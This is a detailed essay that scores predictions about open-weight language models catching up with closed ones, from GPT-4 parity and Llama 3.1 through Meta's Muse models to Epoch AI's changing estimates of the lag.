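Predictions that an open model would match GPT-4 within a year were easy to find at the end of 2023. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge listed "Open-source AI will catch up with GPT-4" among its predictions for 2024. TitanML (since renamed Doubleword), which helped businesses build AI applications, also predicted an open model of GPT-4 quality in 2024. Its co-founder, Arik (2024), scored the prediction a year later in *Reflection on 2024 Predictions*. She says she made it 363 days before 16 December 2024, which gives 19 December 2023. TitanML had a commercial interest in the outcome, since good open models gave its customers more to build with, but the prediction has a date, a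 deadline and a fairly clear target.

The researcher Nathan Lambert held a position between the two camps. The title of his Interconnects essay, *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, implies that an open GPT-4 was coming but would still lack something. One of his headings contrasts models with products. A product like ChatGPT includes much more than the weights, so a company that downloads an equally good model does not get an equally good product. None of the forecasting questions on GPT-4 measured this difference.

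In an early strategy memo reported by The Decoder, Mistral said it intended to be distributing the best open-source text-generative model, "with text and visual output", at the end of June 2024. The founders estimated that GPT-4 alone had cost several hundred million dollars, and said they would need large investments to "compete with and overcome" companies like OpenAI.

Mistral missed the target. Its strongest open model at the deadline, Mixtral 8x22B, produced only text. In February 2024 the company had released a better model, Mistral Large, which came fairly close to GPT-4, according to DailyAI's *Mistral AI releases new model and chatbot to take on GPT-4* (2024). But Mistral sold access to it and did not release its weights. A forecaster could therefore have been right that a maker of open models would approach GPT-4 by early 2024, but wrong that an open model would.

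### Forecasting questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Two websites, Metaculus and Manifold, published probabilities that an open model would equal GPT-4. On Metaculus, people enter forecasts and get a score when the answer is known. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Anyone can write a question on Manifold, which causes most of the problems there.

Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) was the best-worded question. Forecasters predicted whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. The word "original" makes clear which version of GPT-4 is meant, and "available for download" avoids the dispute over what open source means. The question opened on 28 September 2023 and attracted 108 forecasters. It resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the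 day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, more than five months before the deadline.

The last community forecast was 99%, which would give a Brier score of (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001. That is close to perfect, but it is a poor measure of foresight because forecasters could by then tell how the question would probably resolve. Meta had said in April 2024 that it was working on a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and it had released preliminary test results, according to IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant*. A forecast from the autumn of 2023 would be a better test of foresight. Metaculus set the time for its one-off "spot" score at 29 September 2023, a day after the question opened, and a useful Brier score would need the probability from that date.

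Manifold's prices raise a different problem, which is that they are undated. The page for Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* shows two related markets, one at 12% for an open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 and one at 83% for an open model that beats or matches GPT-4 by the end of 2024. If both markets had used the same test, traders would have been giving a 71% chance that such a model would first appear in the second half of the year, when Llama 3.1 405B arrived. That would have been an excellent forecast in December 2023 but a much easier one in May 2024, after Meta's announcement.

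The outcomes are not clear either. Take the 12%. If Llama 3.1 405B was the first open equal of GPT-4, the answer for June was No, and the forecast scores

(0.12 − 0)² = 0.014

But if statistical ties on Epoch AI's index count, DeepSeek-V2 was the first, in May. The answer would then be Yes, and the same forecast scores

(0.12 − 1)² = 0.774

Some traders believed that open models had matched GPT-4 before Llama 3.1. One wrote that several were already better than GPT-4-0314. Another wanted the 83% market to resolve because of Nemotron, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter open-weight model.

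The 83% market, Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, required an open model to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers and picks the better one. The market therefore relied on the kind of evidence that had already misled people about Vicuna. It also didn't specify which version of GPT-4 the model had to match, as two of its few commenters noticed.

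Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* used a single threshold, the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. A commenter pointed out that a model with 13 billion parameters had technically passed it already, because its makers had contaminated its training data with the test to show how easy it is to game a public benchmark. The market's author counted a model as open source if outsiders could get its weights, even if hackers had stolen them, because he was interested in misuse.

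Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* did much worse. An open model had to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, and the market's creator promised to specify X later but apparently never did. The AI research community also had to agree that the model was better, and its "codebase" had to be freely available. After Llama 3.1 405B came out, traders disagreed about the last condition. Some thought the answer was Yes if Llama counted as open source. Others argued for No because Meta had not published all the code, and one asked what "codebase" means for a language model. The creator had stopped replying. The market was resolved as N/A, which voids it, after people had traded 24,000 units of play money, largely on how somebody would read the rules.

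### Llama 3.1 405B against three versions of GPT-4

Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, together with a letter from Mark Zuckerberg on the future of open models. Its Llama Team published the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The team compared the model with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and with GPT-4o, but not with the first GPT-4, which was the target of the Metaculus question. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, on a website that collects published scores, fills part of the gap:

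| Test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 41.4 | 53.6 | 51.1 |

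Llama is ahead of the first GPT-4 on all four tests with available scores, but these results do not prove much. Its two large leads are on HumanEval (programming) and MATH (mathematics), which were easy to improve on by 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the same release, also beat the first GPT-4 on both tests, with 72.6 and 51.9, but it scored only 69.4 on MMLU and was not GPT-4's equal overall. Mixtral 8x22B had passed GPT-4 on both tests in April 2024, with 75.6 and 54.1, but was nearly ten points behind on MMLU.

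Llama leads by less than a point on MMLU, and scores can easily differ by that much between testers. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo has a lower MMLU score than the original GPT-4, though it is much better at programming and mathematics. The most likely reason for the lower score is that Meta's team and OpenAI ran the test differently.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is better evidence because it covers sixteen tests. Llama scored higher on fourteen, tied on one, and lost one, a search for several facts hidden in a long text, by 98.1 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the first GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so a model that beats Turbo this consistently very probably beats the first GPT-4 too. Llama also scored higher than the first GPT-4 on the private test WeirdML and on Epoch AI's index, where even the low end of Llama's confidence interval is above GPT-4's score.

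One could doubt the sixteen results because Meta published them itself and most of the tests are public. Its researchers did examine one form of tuning. Near the end of training, they gave two unfinished models extra practice on the training problems that come with GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks. The 8B model's scores rose by 24% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the effect on the 405B model was negligible. The researchers then left such problems out of the data for this last stage of training. The experiment suggests that the large model's mathematics results owed little to that kind of practice, but test questions may still have been in the 15.6 trillion tokens of text it learned from.

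Llama roughly matches GPT-4o, scoring higher on nine of the sixteen tests and lower on seven, but GPT-4o tends to do better on the harder ones, such as GPQA and MATH. Compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model on Epoch's index, Llama scores higher on eight tests, the same on one and lower on six, including GPQA, where it trails by more than eight points. GPT-4o could also handle images and speech. Meta had added both to Llama 3 in experiments but did not release those versions.

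IBM called this "unprecedented parity" with the leading closed models. The investor Nathan Benaich reached a similar conclusion in his survey of the field that October. According to Kahn's (2024) summary in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, the survey found that Llama 3.1 405B and several closed models had equalled GPT-4o or narrowly passed it on some benchmarks. Llama had therefore clearly matched the first GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release, and had passed the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It had roughly matched GPT-4o on text alone.

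### What the model cost, and what that says about Altman and Sutskever

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

which is the figure in Meta's paper, and almost 50 times what the largest Llama 2 took. Suppose that one chip manages 400 trillion of these operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The training run then takes about 26 million chip-hours and costs about $53 million, before paying for staff, data or failed experiments. These are round assumptions and the true cost could well be twice as high. But the first open model that clearly equalled GPT-4 plainly did not come from a team with $10 million, so it gives no reason to think Altman was wrong about small budgets.

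Two months after Sernau had predicted in a memo that individuals making cheap updates would win, Sutskever predicted that open models would increasingly come from large firms, because each generation took more work. Sutskever was right. Meta's team attributed its progress mainly to better data and more training. It avoided the mixture-of-experts design, Toews's example of what followers copy, because it thought an ordinary model would train more stably. Meta probably learned from OpenAI mainly that a model of this size would be worth the money, rather than how to design one.

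### How the forecasts scored

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | June 2023 | an open GPT-4, perhaps one day | fixed | not testable |
| The Algorithmic Bridge | end of 2023 | open models catch up with GPT-4 in 2024 | fixed | right |
| Arik | December 2023 | GPT-4 quality from an open model in 2024 | fixed | right |
| Sutskever | June 2023 | always a gap between open and private models | moving | partly right |
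| Toews | end of 2023 | closed models meaningfully ahead in 2024 and beyond | moving | partly right |
| Mistral | 2023 | the best open model, with visual output, by the end of June 2024 | moving | wrong |

The optimists were right that an open model would match GPT-4, and no named doubter had predicted otherwise. Arik and The Algorithmic Bridge would both have been wrong if it had taken another six months. But Llama 3.1 405B fulfilled both predictions, so they count as one success rather than two. It is also hard to tell how bold they were. If most informed people already expected an open GPT-4 within the year, the optimists had only repeated the common view. The early Metaculus forecasts would be the best evidence of what people expected, but they are missing.

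The doubters did better at predicting whether open models would catch the advancing frontier. Nobody released an open model in 2024 that clearly led the closed ones, so the advocates Toews was answering, whom he didn't name, were too hopeful if they expected open models to overtake closed ones within the year.

Toews judged his forecast fully correct in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?* (Toews, 2024). He granted that Llama 3 and the delays to GPT-5 had made it tempting to think the gap was closing, until OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. That release is a good reason to say that closed models were ahead in the autumn, but it doesn't cover the summer. From 23 July to 12 September, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, Llama 3.1 405B was statistically tied with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. The closed model's one-point lead was well inside the margin of error and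 hardly what Toews meant by a meaningful lead. His forecast failed for those 51 days and seems to have held for most of the other 315 days of 2024.

He also conceded that open rivals to o1 had appeared within months, and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview seemed to perform about as well. If so, his prediction was failing again in December, when he marked it correct. He defended it by saying that the most important new ideas still came from closed laboratories. That may be true, but his prediction was about performance. He probably didn't need this defense, because he seems to have overrated QwQ. On Raschka's chart, no open model reached o1-preview's level until DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

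Sutskever's "always" is a stronger claim than Toews's because a single exception would refute it. The summer of 2024 was an exception under Epoch's rule for ties, although a small gap remained in the raw scores on its index. Sutskever also suggested that the gap might be growing. That was too hedged to be wrong, but the gap shrank over the next thirteen months.

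## Meta's prediction that Llama would lead the industry

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that from the following year "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry". This moving-target forecast went further than earlier predictions of an open GPT-4, since Llama would have to beat whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by then. It is easier to score than most forecasts because it names a product and a starting date.

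Zuckerberg's main argument was a comparison with Linux. The big computer companies had each developed their own closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux first attracted users because it was cheap and anyone could change its code. He said it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, and he expected AI to develop similarly.

The comparison with Linux is weak on how each project improves, which matters most for the forecast. Programmers send in changes to Linux, and its maintainers merge them into the next version, so each version builds on the work of thousands of people. Meta trained each generation of Llama itself, and an outsider's fine-tuned Llama 3 did not become part of Llama 4. Outsiders did write software that made Llama cheaper to run, but much of it worked just as well for rival open models.

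He also explained why giving the weights away suited Meta. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so free weights would not reduce its revenue. These are reasons to expect Meta to keep releasing weights, but not to expect its models to be the best.

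For that he relied on a trend. Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models in 2023, he wrote, while Llama 3 was competitive with the most advanced ones in 2024 and ahead in some areas. That was a fair description of text-only tests, but two points make a thin trend, and by Toews's argument catching up is easier than overtaking. Meta had also used almost 50 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for the largest Llama 2. Another jump of that size would have taken

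50 × 3.8 × 10²⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations

If one chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, that much compute would take about 1.3 billion chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly what Zuckerberg described for Llama 4 in October 2024, would have needed a year and a half. Meta therefore could not repeat the jump in compute within a year, though better methods could still have made up the difference.

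Zuckerberg made the forecast more specific on 24 January 2025, when he wrote on Facebook that Llama 4 would become the leading state-of-the-art model that year. Five days later he told investors that the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive, and the goal for Llama 4 was to lead.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which it called its most powerful model yet and a "teacher" for the others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta used Behemoth's outputs to train the smaller models, a technique called distillation.

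Maverick, the larger of the two released models, did not continue the trend in compute. It has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for any one token, and it learned from about 22 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. This leaves out the compute behind Behemoth, from which Maverick benefited. But even Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and some 30 trillion tokens, comes to only about 1.4 times Llama 3.1.

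In independent tests, Maverick was well behind the best closed models, trailing by nearly seven months on Epoch AI's index. This was partly because neither Llama 4 model reasoned step by step before answering, while the leading closed models did by then. Maverick compared better with other models that answered directly. In the days after the release, Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched off, though behind the latest DeepSeek-V3. But the lack of reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because Maverick did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning on a programming test run by the makers of the coding tool Aider. Maverick solved about 16% of the tasks, compared with 60% for Claude and 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons.

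Meta had advertised a much better result on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. A version of Maverick had come second there, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement called this an "experimental chat version", and people who downloaded Maverick noticed that its answers were shorter and plainer than the experimental version's. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Since nobody outside Meta could download the experimental version, its second place doesn't count as a result for an open model.

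Critics also claimed that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, and *Life After Llama* links this allegation to Meta's later reorganisation of its AI laboratories. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to a different practice, using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a similar account in January 2026.

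Behemoth was Llama's last chance to lead in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta's new AI leaders had discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Meta had still not released Behemoth's weights in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) described Maverick as the company's last open release before that month.

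Llama had by then lost its lead among open models too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis called the most intelligent American open-weight model, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. That placed it ahead of Maverick, which was four months old, but it ranked behind DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta rebuilt its AI work around new people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. At first Meta didn't sell access through a public API either, so Fortune called the model "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models.

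Muse Spark was much closer to the frontier than Llama 4 had been. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it 52 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese open-model developer Z.ai, scored lower.

In July Meta began charging developers for access to a successor, Muse Spark 1.1. This was the first time Meta had sold access to any of its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. One of the reasons Zuckerberg gave in his letter, that Meta did not sell access, no longer applied.

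A month later he again made the case for open models, arguing in an essay of 10 August that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, Fortune reported. The same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On the version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis used that month, Llama 4 Maverick scored 14, Glimmer 35 and the still-closed Muse Spark 1.2 57. Glimmer was a large improvement on Llama 4, but it was 22 points behind Meta's closed model.

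Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. It built the model from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The weights came out at least 66 days after the closed version. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early September that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full.

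Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Its licence is stricter than Glimmer's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. DeepSeek's licences set no such limit. The model still counts as open-weight, but the condition affects hosting companies, which many customers would need because few have the hardware to run so large a model themselves.

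Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it led the others "by quite some margin". He estimated that Meta and the American startup Reflection, which had just announced a model, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open still trailed Chinese models that were several months old. Meta claimed that it rivalled the leading Chinese models and sometimes beat them (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*). In Meta's own results, the model scored 76.4 on one programming test, against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Moonshot then released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi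 K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

### Meta's account of its change of course

Meta doesn't describe this as abandoning open models. In April 2024, three months before the letter, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that stronger AI would bring new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Muse Spark came out, Wang said Meta planned to open-source future versions, and six months later it did. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said in October 2026 that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

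Zuckerberg's earlier caveat means he didn't break a promise. But safety alone is not a very convincing explanation for keeping the first Muse Spark closed, because people could already download Chinese models that were nearly as capable. The Decoder suggested that Meta kept it closed because the company's enormous spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself. Meta's decision to sell access three months later fits that explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

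### Scoring the forecast

Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong. No Llama model was the most advanced in the industry at any time in 2025, and Maverick was not close. The forecast also fails on a more generous reading of "starting next year" as the beginning of a period in which Llama would take the lead, because Meta released no further generation of Llama and put its effort into Muse. Counting Muse as Llama under another name doesn't change the result. Three closed models were still ahead of Muse Spark in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index at the end of that October.

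A weaker version of the prediction, that some open model from any developer would lead in 2025, was also wrong, but by less. Zuckerberg didn't claim this, though his comparison with Linux would support it as well as it supports the claim about Llama. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January. On the Intelligence Index as it stood around the turn of the year, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, scored 42 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51. Open models led on some individual tests during the year, but none took the overall lead.

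The two readings turned out differently because other companies replaced Meta. Meta released no open weights for 16 months after Llama 4, while Chinese developers kept improving theirs. A forecast about open models in general therefore depended much less on one company's decisions than a forecast about Llama did, although it still depended on a small group of companies.

### One company's weights, and its forecasts about itself

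A forecast that Meta will give the world the leading model requires Meta both to build it and to release it:

P(Meta's open model leads) = P(Meta builds the leading model) × P(Meta releases the weights, if it leads)

As an invented example, a forecaster in July 2024 might have given Meta a 40% chance of building the best model. Because Meta had released the weights of every main Llama model since Llama 2, the forecaster might also have given it a 90% chance of releasing the weights if it took the lead. Together, these give a 36% chance that Meta would lead with an open model. But Meta had released the earlier weights while it was behind or roughly level, when it had less to lose by giving them away. If the chance of release falls to 30% once a model leads, the combined chance is only 12%. Meta's behaviour since then makes the lower figure look more reasonable. It kept Muse Spark closed as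 it approached the frontier, and opened version 1.2 after it had something better to sell. Mistral had done much the same with Mistral Large.

Zuckerberg had information that outsiders lacked, such as how many chips Meta would have and how early versions of Llama 4 were doing. He knew much less about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were preparing, which mattered just as much to the forecast. He also had reason to sound confident, because he wanted developers to build on Llama and they are more likely to do so if they expect it to become the best. His remark to investors about Llama 4 described a goal, which an executive may sensibly set even when the odds are poor.

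A reader in July 2024 should therefore have thought Llama much less likely to lead than Zuckerberg's confident tone suggested, though it is hard to say how much less likely. Mistral and Meta both predicted success for their own open models and both were wrong, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

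## Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, from one year to four months

Unlike Meta, which predicted that Llama would lead, Epoch AI had no model of its own to promote. Most of what it published about open models was measurement rather than prediction. Between November 2024 and October 2026 it published four estimates of how far open models were behind, and a fifth for Chinese models, most of which are open. Epoch AI kept changing what it compared and how it counted, so the apparent trend in the estimates, from a year down to three months and then up again, may partly reflect those changes.

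| Published | Comparison | Lag | Score gap | When the follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | open and closed, on separate benchmarks | about a year (5 to 22 months) | – | – |
| October 2025 | open and closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) | the difference is not statistically significant |
| turn of 2025–26 | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) | – | within one point |
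| May 2026 | open and closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) | it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled data sets |
| October 2026 | open and closed, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months | – | – |

### November 2024: about a year

Ben Cottier led the first study, which covered hundreds of notable models released since 2018. He told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed ones "with a lag of about one year". His team compared the top models' results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The lag depended heavily on the test, and Epoch AI later restated it as a range of 5 to 22 months.

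Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Epoch AI called this consistent with a lag of 5 to 22 months, a range so wide that it is hard to contradict, but the finding also narrows that range. The best open model of any size can't be further behind than the best small one, so lags of 12 to 22 months had disappeared on those tests. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

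Cottier's team also compared training compute, because it had been a good guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's later tables, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and 16 months later Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. Open models had therefore caught up with GPT-4 in compute as well as score by July 2024.

Compute stopped working as a guide five months later. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of what GPT-4 took, and the model scored seven points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. TIME had noted that open models can sometimes do as well with less compute because algorithms improve. But anyone using compute to judge when open models would next catch up would have looked for a training run far larger than DeepSeek's.

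The November study contained little about the future, and the remark that Llama 4 might narrow the gap came from TIME. Epoch AI's researchers wrote that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them. That sentence is in the present tense, but it implies that the lag will last, because policymakers can only use the window if it is still there next year.

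### The index behind the later figures

From October 2025 on, Epoch AI based its estimates on the ECI instead of separate benchmarks. No single benchmark works for the whole period, because the early ones became too easy and the later ones would have given early models a score near zero. An index can get around this with item response theory, the method from school testing, whose usual formula is

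expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88% and a model ten points below it 12%.

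Epoch AI's scores use arbitrary units. Its tables put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 from one edition to the next, so these two models apparently fix the scale, and one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The other scores can change whenever Epoch AI adds results. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 144.16 in the October 2025 table and 147.27 in the May 2026 table. Its distance from GPT-5 fell from 5.8 points to 2.7, although neither model had changed. A lag calculated from one edition may therefore differ in the next.

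### October 2025: three months on average

Epoch AI measured the lag at every score that both open models and the frontier had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI rounded it down to 3 in the headline. The score gap, averaged over dates, was about 7 points, but its interval of 0 to 14 was compatible with no gap.

Epoch AI did not measure a nine-month fall in the lag, although its new headline figure was nine months lower than its earlier "about one year". The new average begins in January 2023, so 22 of its 34 months came before the November 2024 study, and those months include the long wait for an open model that matched GPT-4. Most of the difference between the two figures must come from the change in method.

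The two methods give different lags for the same date. In early November 2024, Cottier put the best open model about a year behind. The October 2025 rule counts Llama 3.1 405B as level with the frontier until 12 September 2024, so under that rule open models had been behind for less than two months when his study appeared.

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* had named Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4, but under the rule for ties, the earlier DeepSeek-V2 counts as the first.

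Averaging over scores rather than days shortened the estimated lag further. The best closed score rose little during the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4, so that period counted for less in the average.

### May 2026: four months, or six

The next estimate covers only 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI went through the period day by day:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
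2. Make many altered copies of the benchmark data and fit the index again to each one.
3. In each copy, compare the open model with every closed model that once held the lead.
4. Count the open model as level with a past leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the copies.
5. Find the latest date on which the leader was a model that it counts as level with, and count the days since then.

The lag is the average over all the days. The altered copies in the second step are called bootstrap samples. To make one, Epoch AI draws results at random from the full set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some results appear several times and others are missing. If one model leads another only because of a few lucky results, their order will flip in many of the copies.

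Take Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60, more than GPT-5 (150.00) but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45). Going by these scores alone, Kimi would have been level with the frontier until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Its lag on arrival was therefore 153 days, or five months. By 28 May the lag had grown to 191 days. (Starting the clock at GPT-5's own release would make it 256 days on arrival, but Epoch AI asks when the frontier was last at a level Kimi could match, and GPT-5's level held until November.)

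The 5% rule can shorten this lag. Suppose there were 1,000 bootstrap samples and Kimi scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in 80 of them. That is 8%, so Kimi would count as level with Gemini, although Gemini was ahead in the other 920. The clock would then start when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored slightly higher again. If Kimi also passed the 5% test against GPT-5.2, the clock would start later still:

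| Latest closed leader that Kimi counts as level with | Next leader, and its release date | Kimi's lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

The published confidence intervals are much too wide to identify ties. Kimi's interval, 148.44 to 159.28, overlaps that of GPT-5.5 Pro (155.79 to 167.47), which scored nearly eight points more. Much of this uncertainty is about the scale itself and shifts the scores of all the recent models up or down together. Epoch AI removes this shared error by comparing two models within the same copy of the data.

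When Epoch AI required the open model to have the strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The best closed score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the two-month difference means that the four-month estimate allows open models a shortfall of roughly two points. This allowance always favours the open side, and it grows when the data are noisier. Four months is roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago a closed model first reached the best open score.

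The 8-point score gap makes no allowance for ties, so it fits a lag of six months better than one of four. Epoch AI compared it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI reasonably described the new lag as slightly larger than the October one, but there is little reason to think the actual lag had changed. Four months is well inside the October interval, and Epoch AI had changed both its test for a tie and its averaging method between the two estimates. The estimates give equally little support to the claim, in the introduction to Epoch AI's page on open-weight models, that open models are "getting closer" to the best proprietary ones.

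### Chinese models against American ones

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model with the best American one for every day since 2023. The Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time was American. Epoch AI wrote that this gap closely resembled the one between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

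Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for Chinese models is twice the 3.5 months it had published for open models shortly before. Several differences in method tend to raise the Chinese figure. Epoch counted two models as equal if they were within one point of each other, which was probably stricter than a significance test. It averaged the lag over days, so the 14 months before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, in May 2024, counted in full. It also left out Llama 3.1 405B, the American open model that had tied with the frontier that summer. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable, although people often treat "Chinese" and "open" as the same thing.

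In the same comparison, the lag fell from 14 months in early 2024 to a few months, and then grew again. When Epoch AI published the figures, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2.5 had passed it by late January 2026, according to the scores in Epoch AI's May table.

### Cyber skills

On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate for cybersecurity, based on a version of the index for that field. According to Epoch AI's summary, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Two weeks later its researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

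Open models may be hardly any further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields. The cybersecurity lag of six to seven months is best compared with the general lag of six months, rather than the one of four, because the summary describes a match in score and the six-month figure was measured on that basis.

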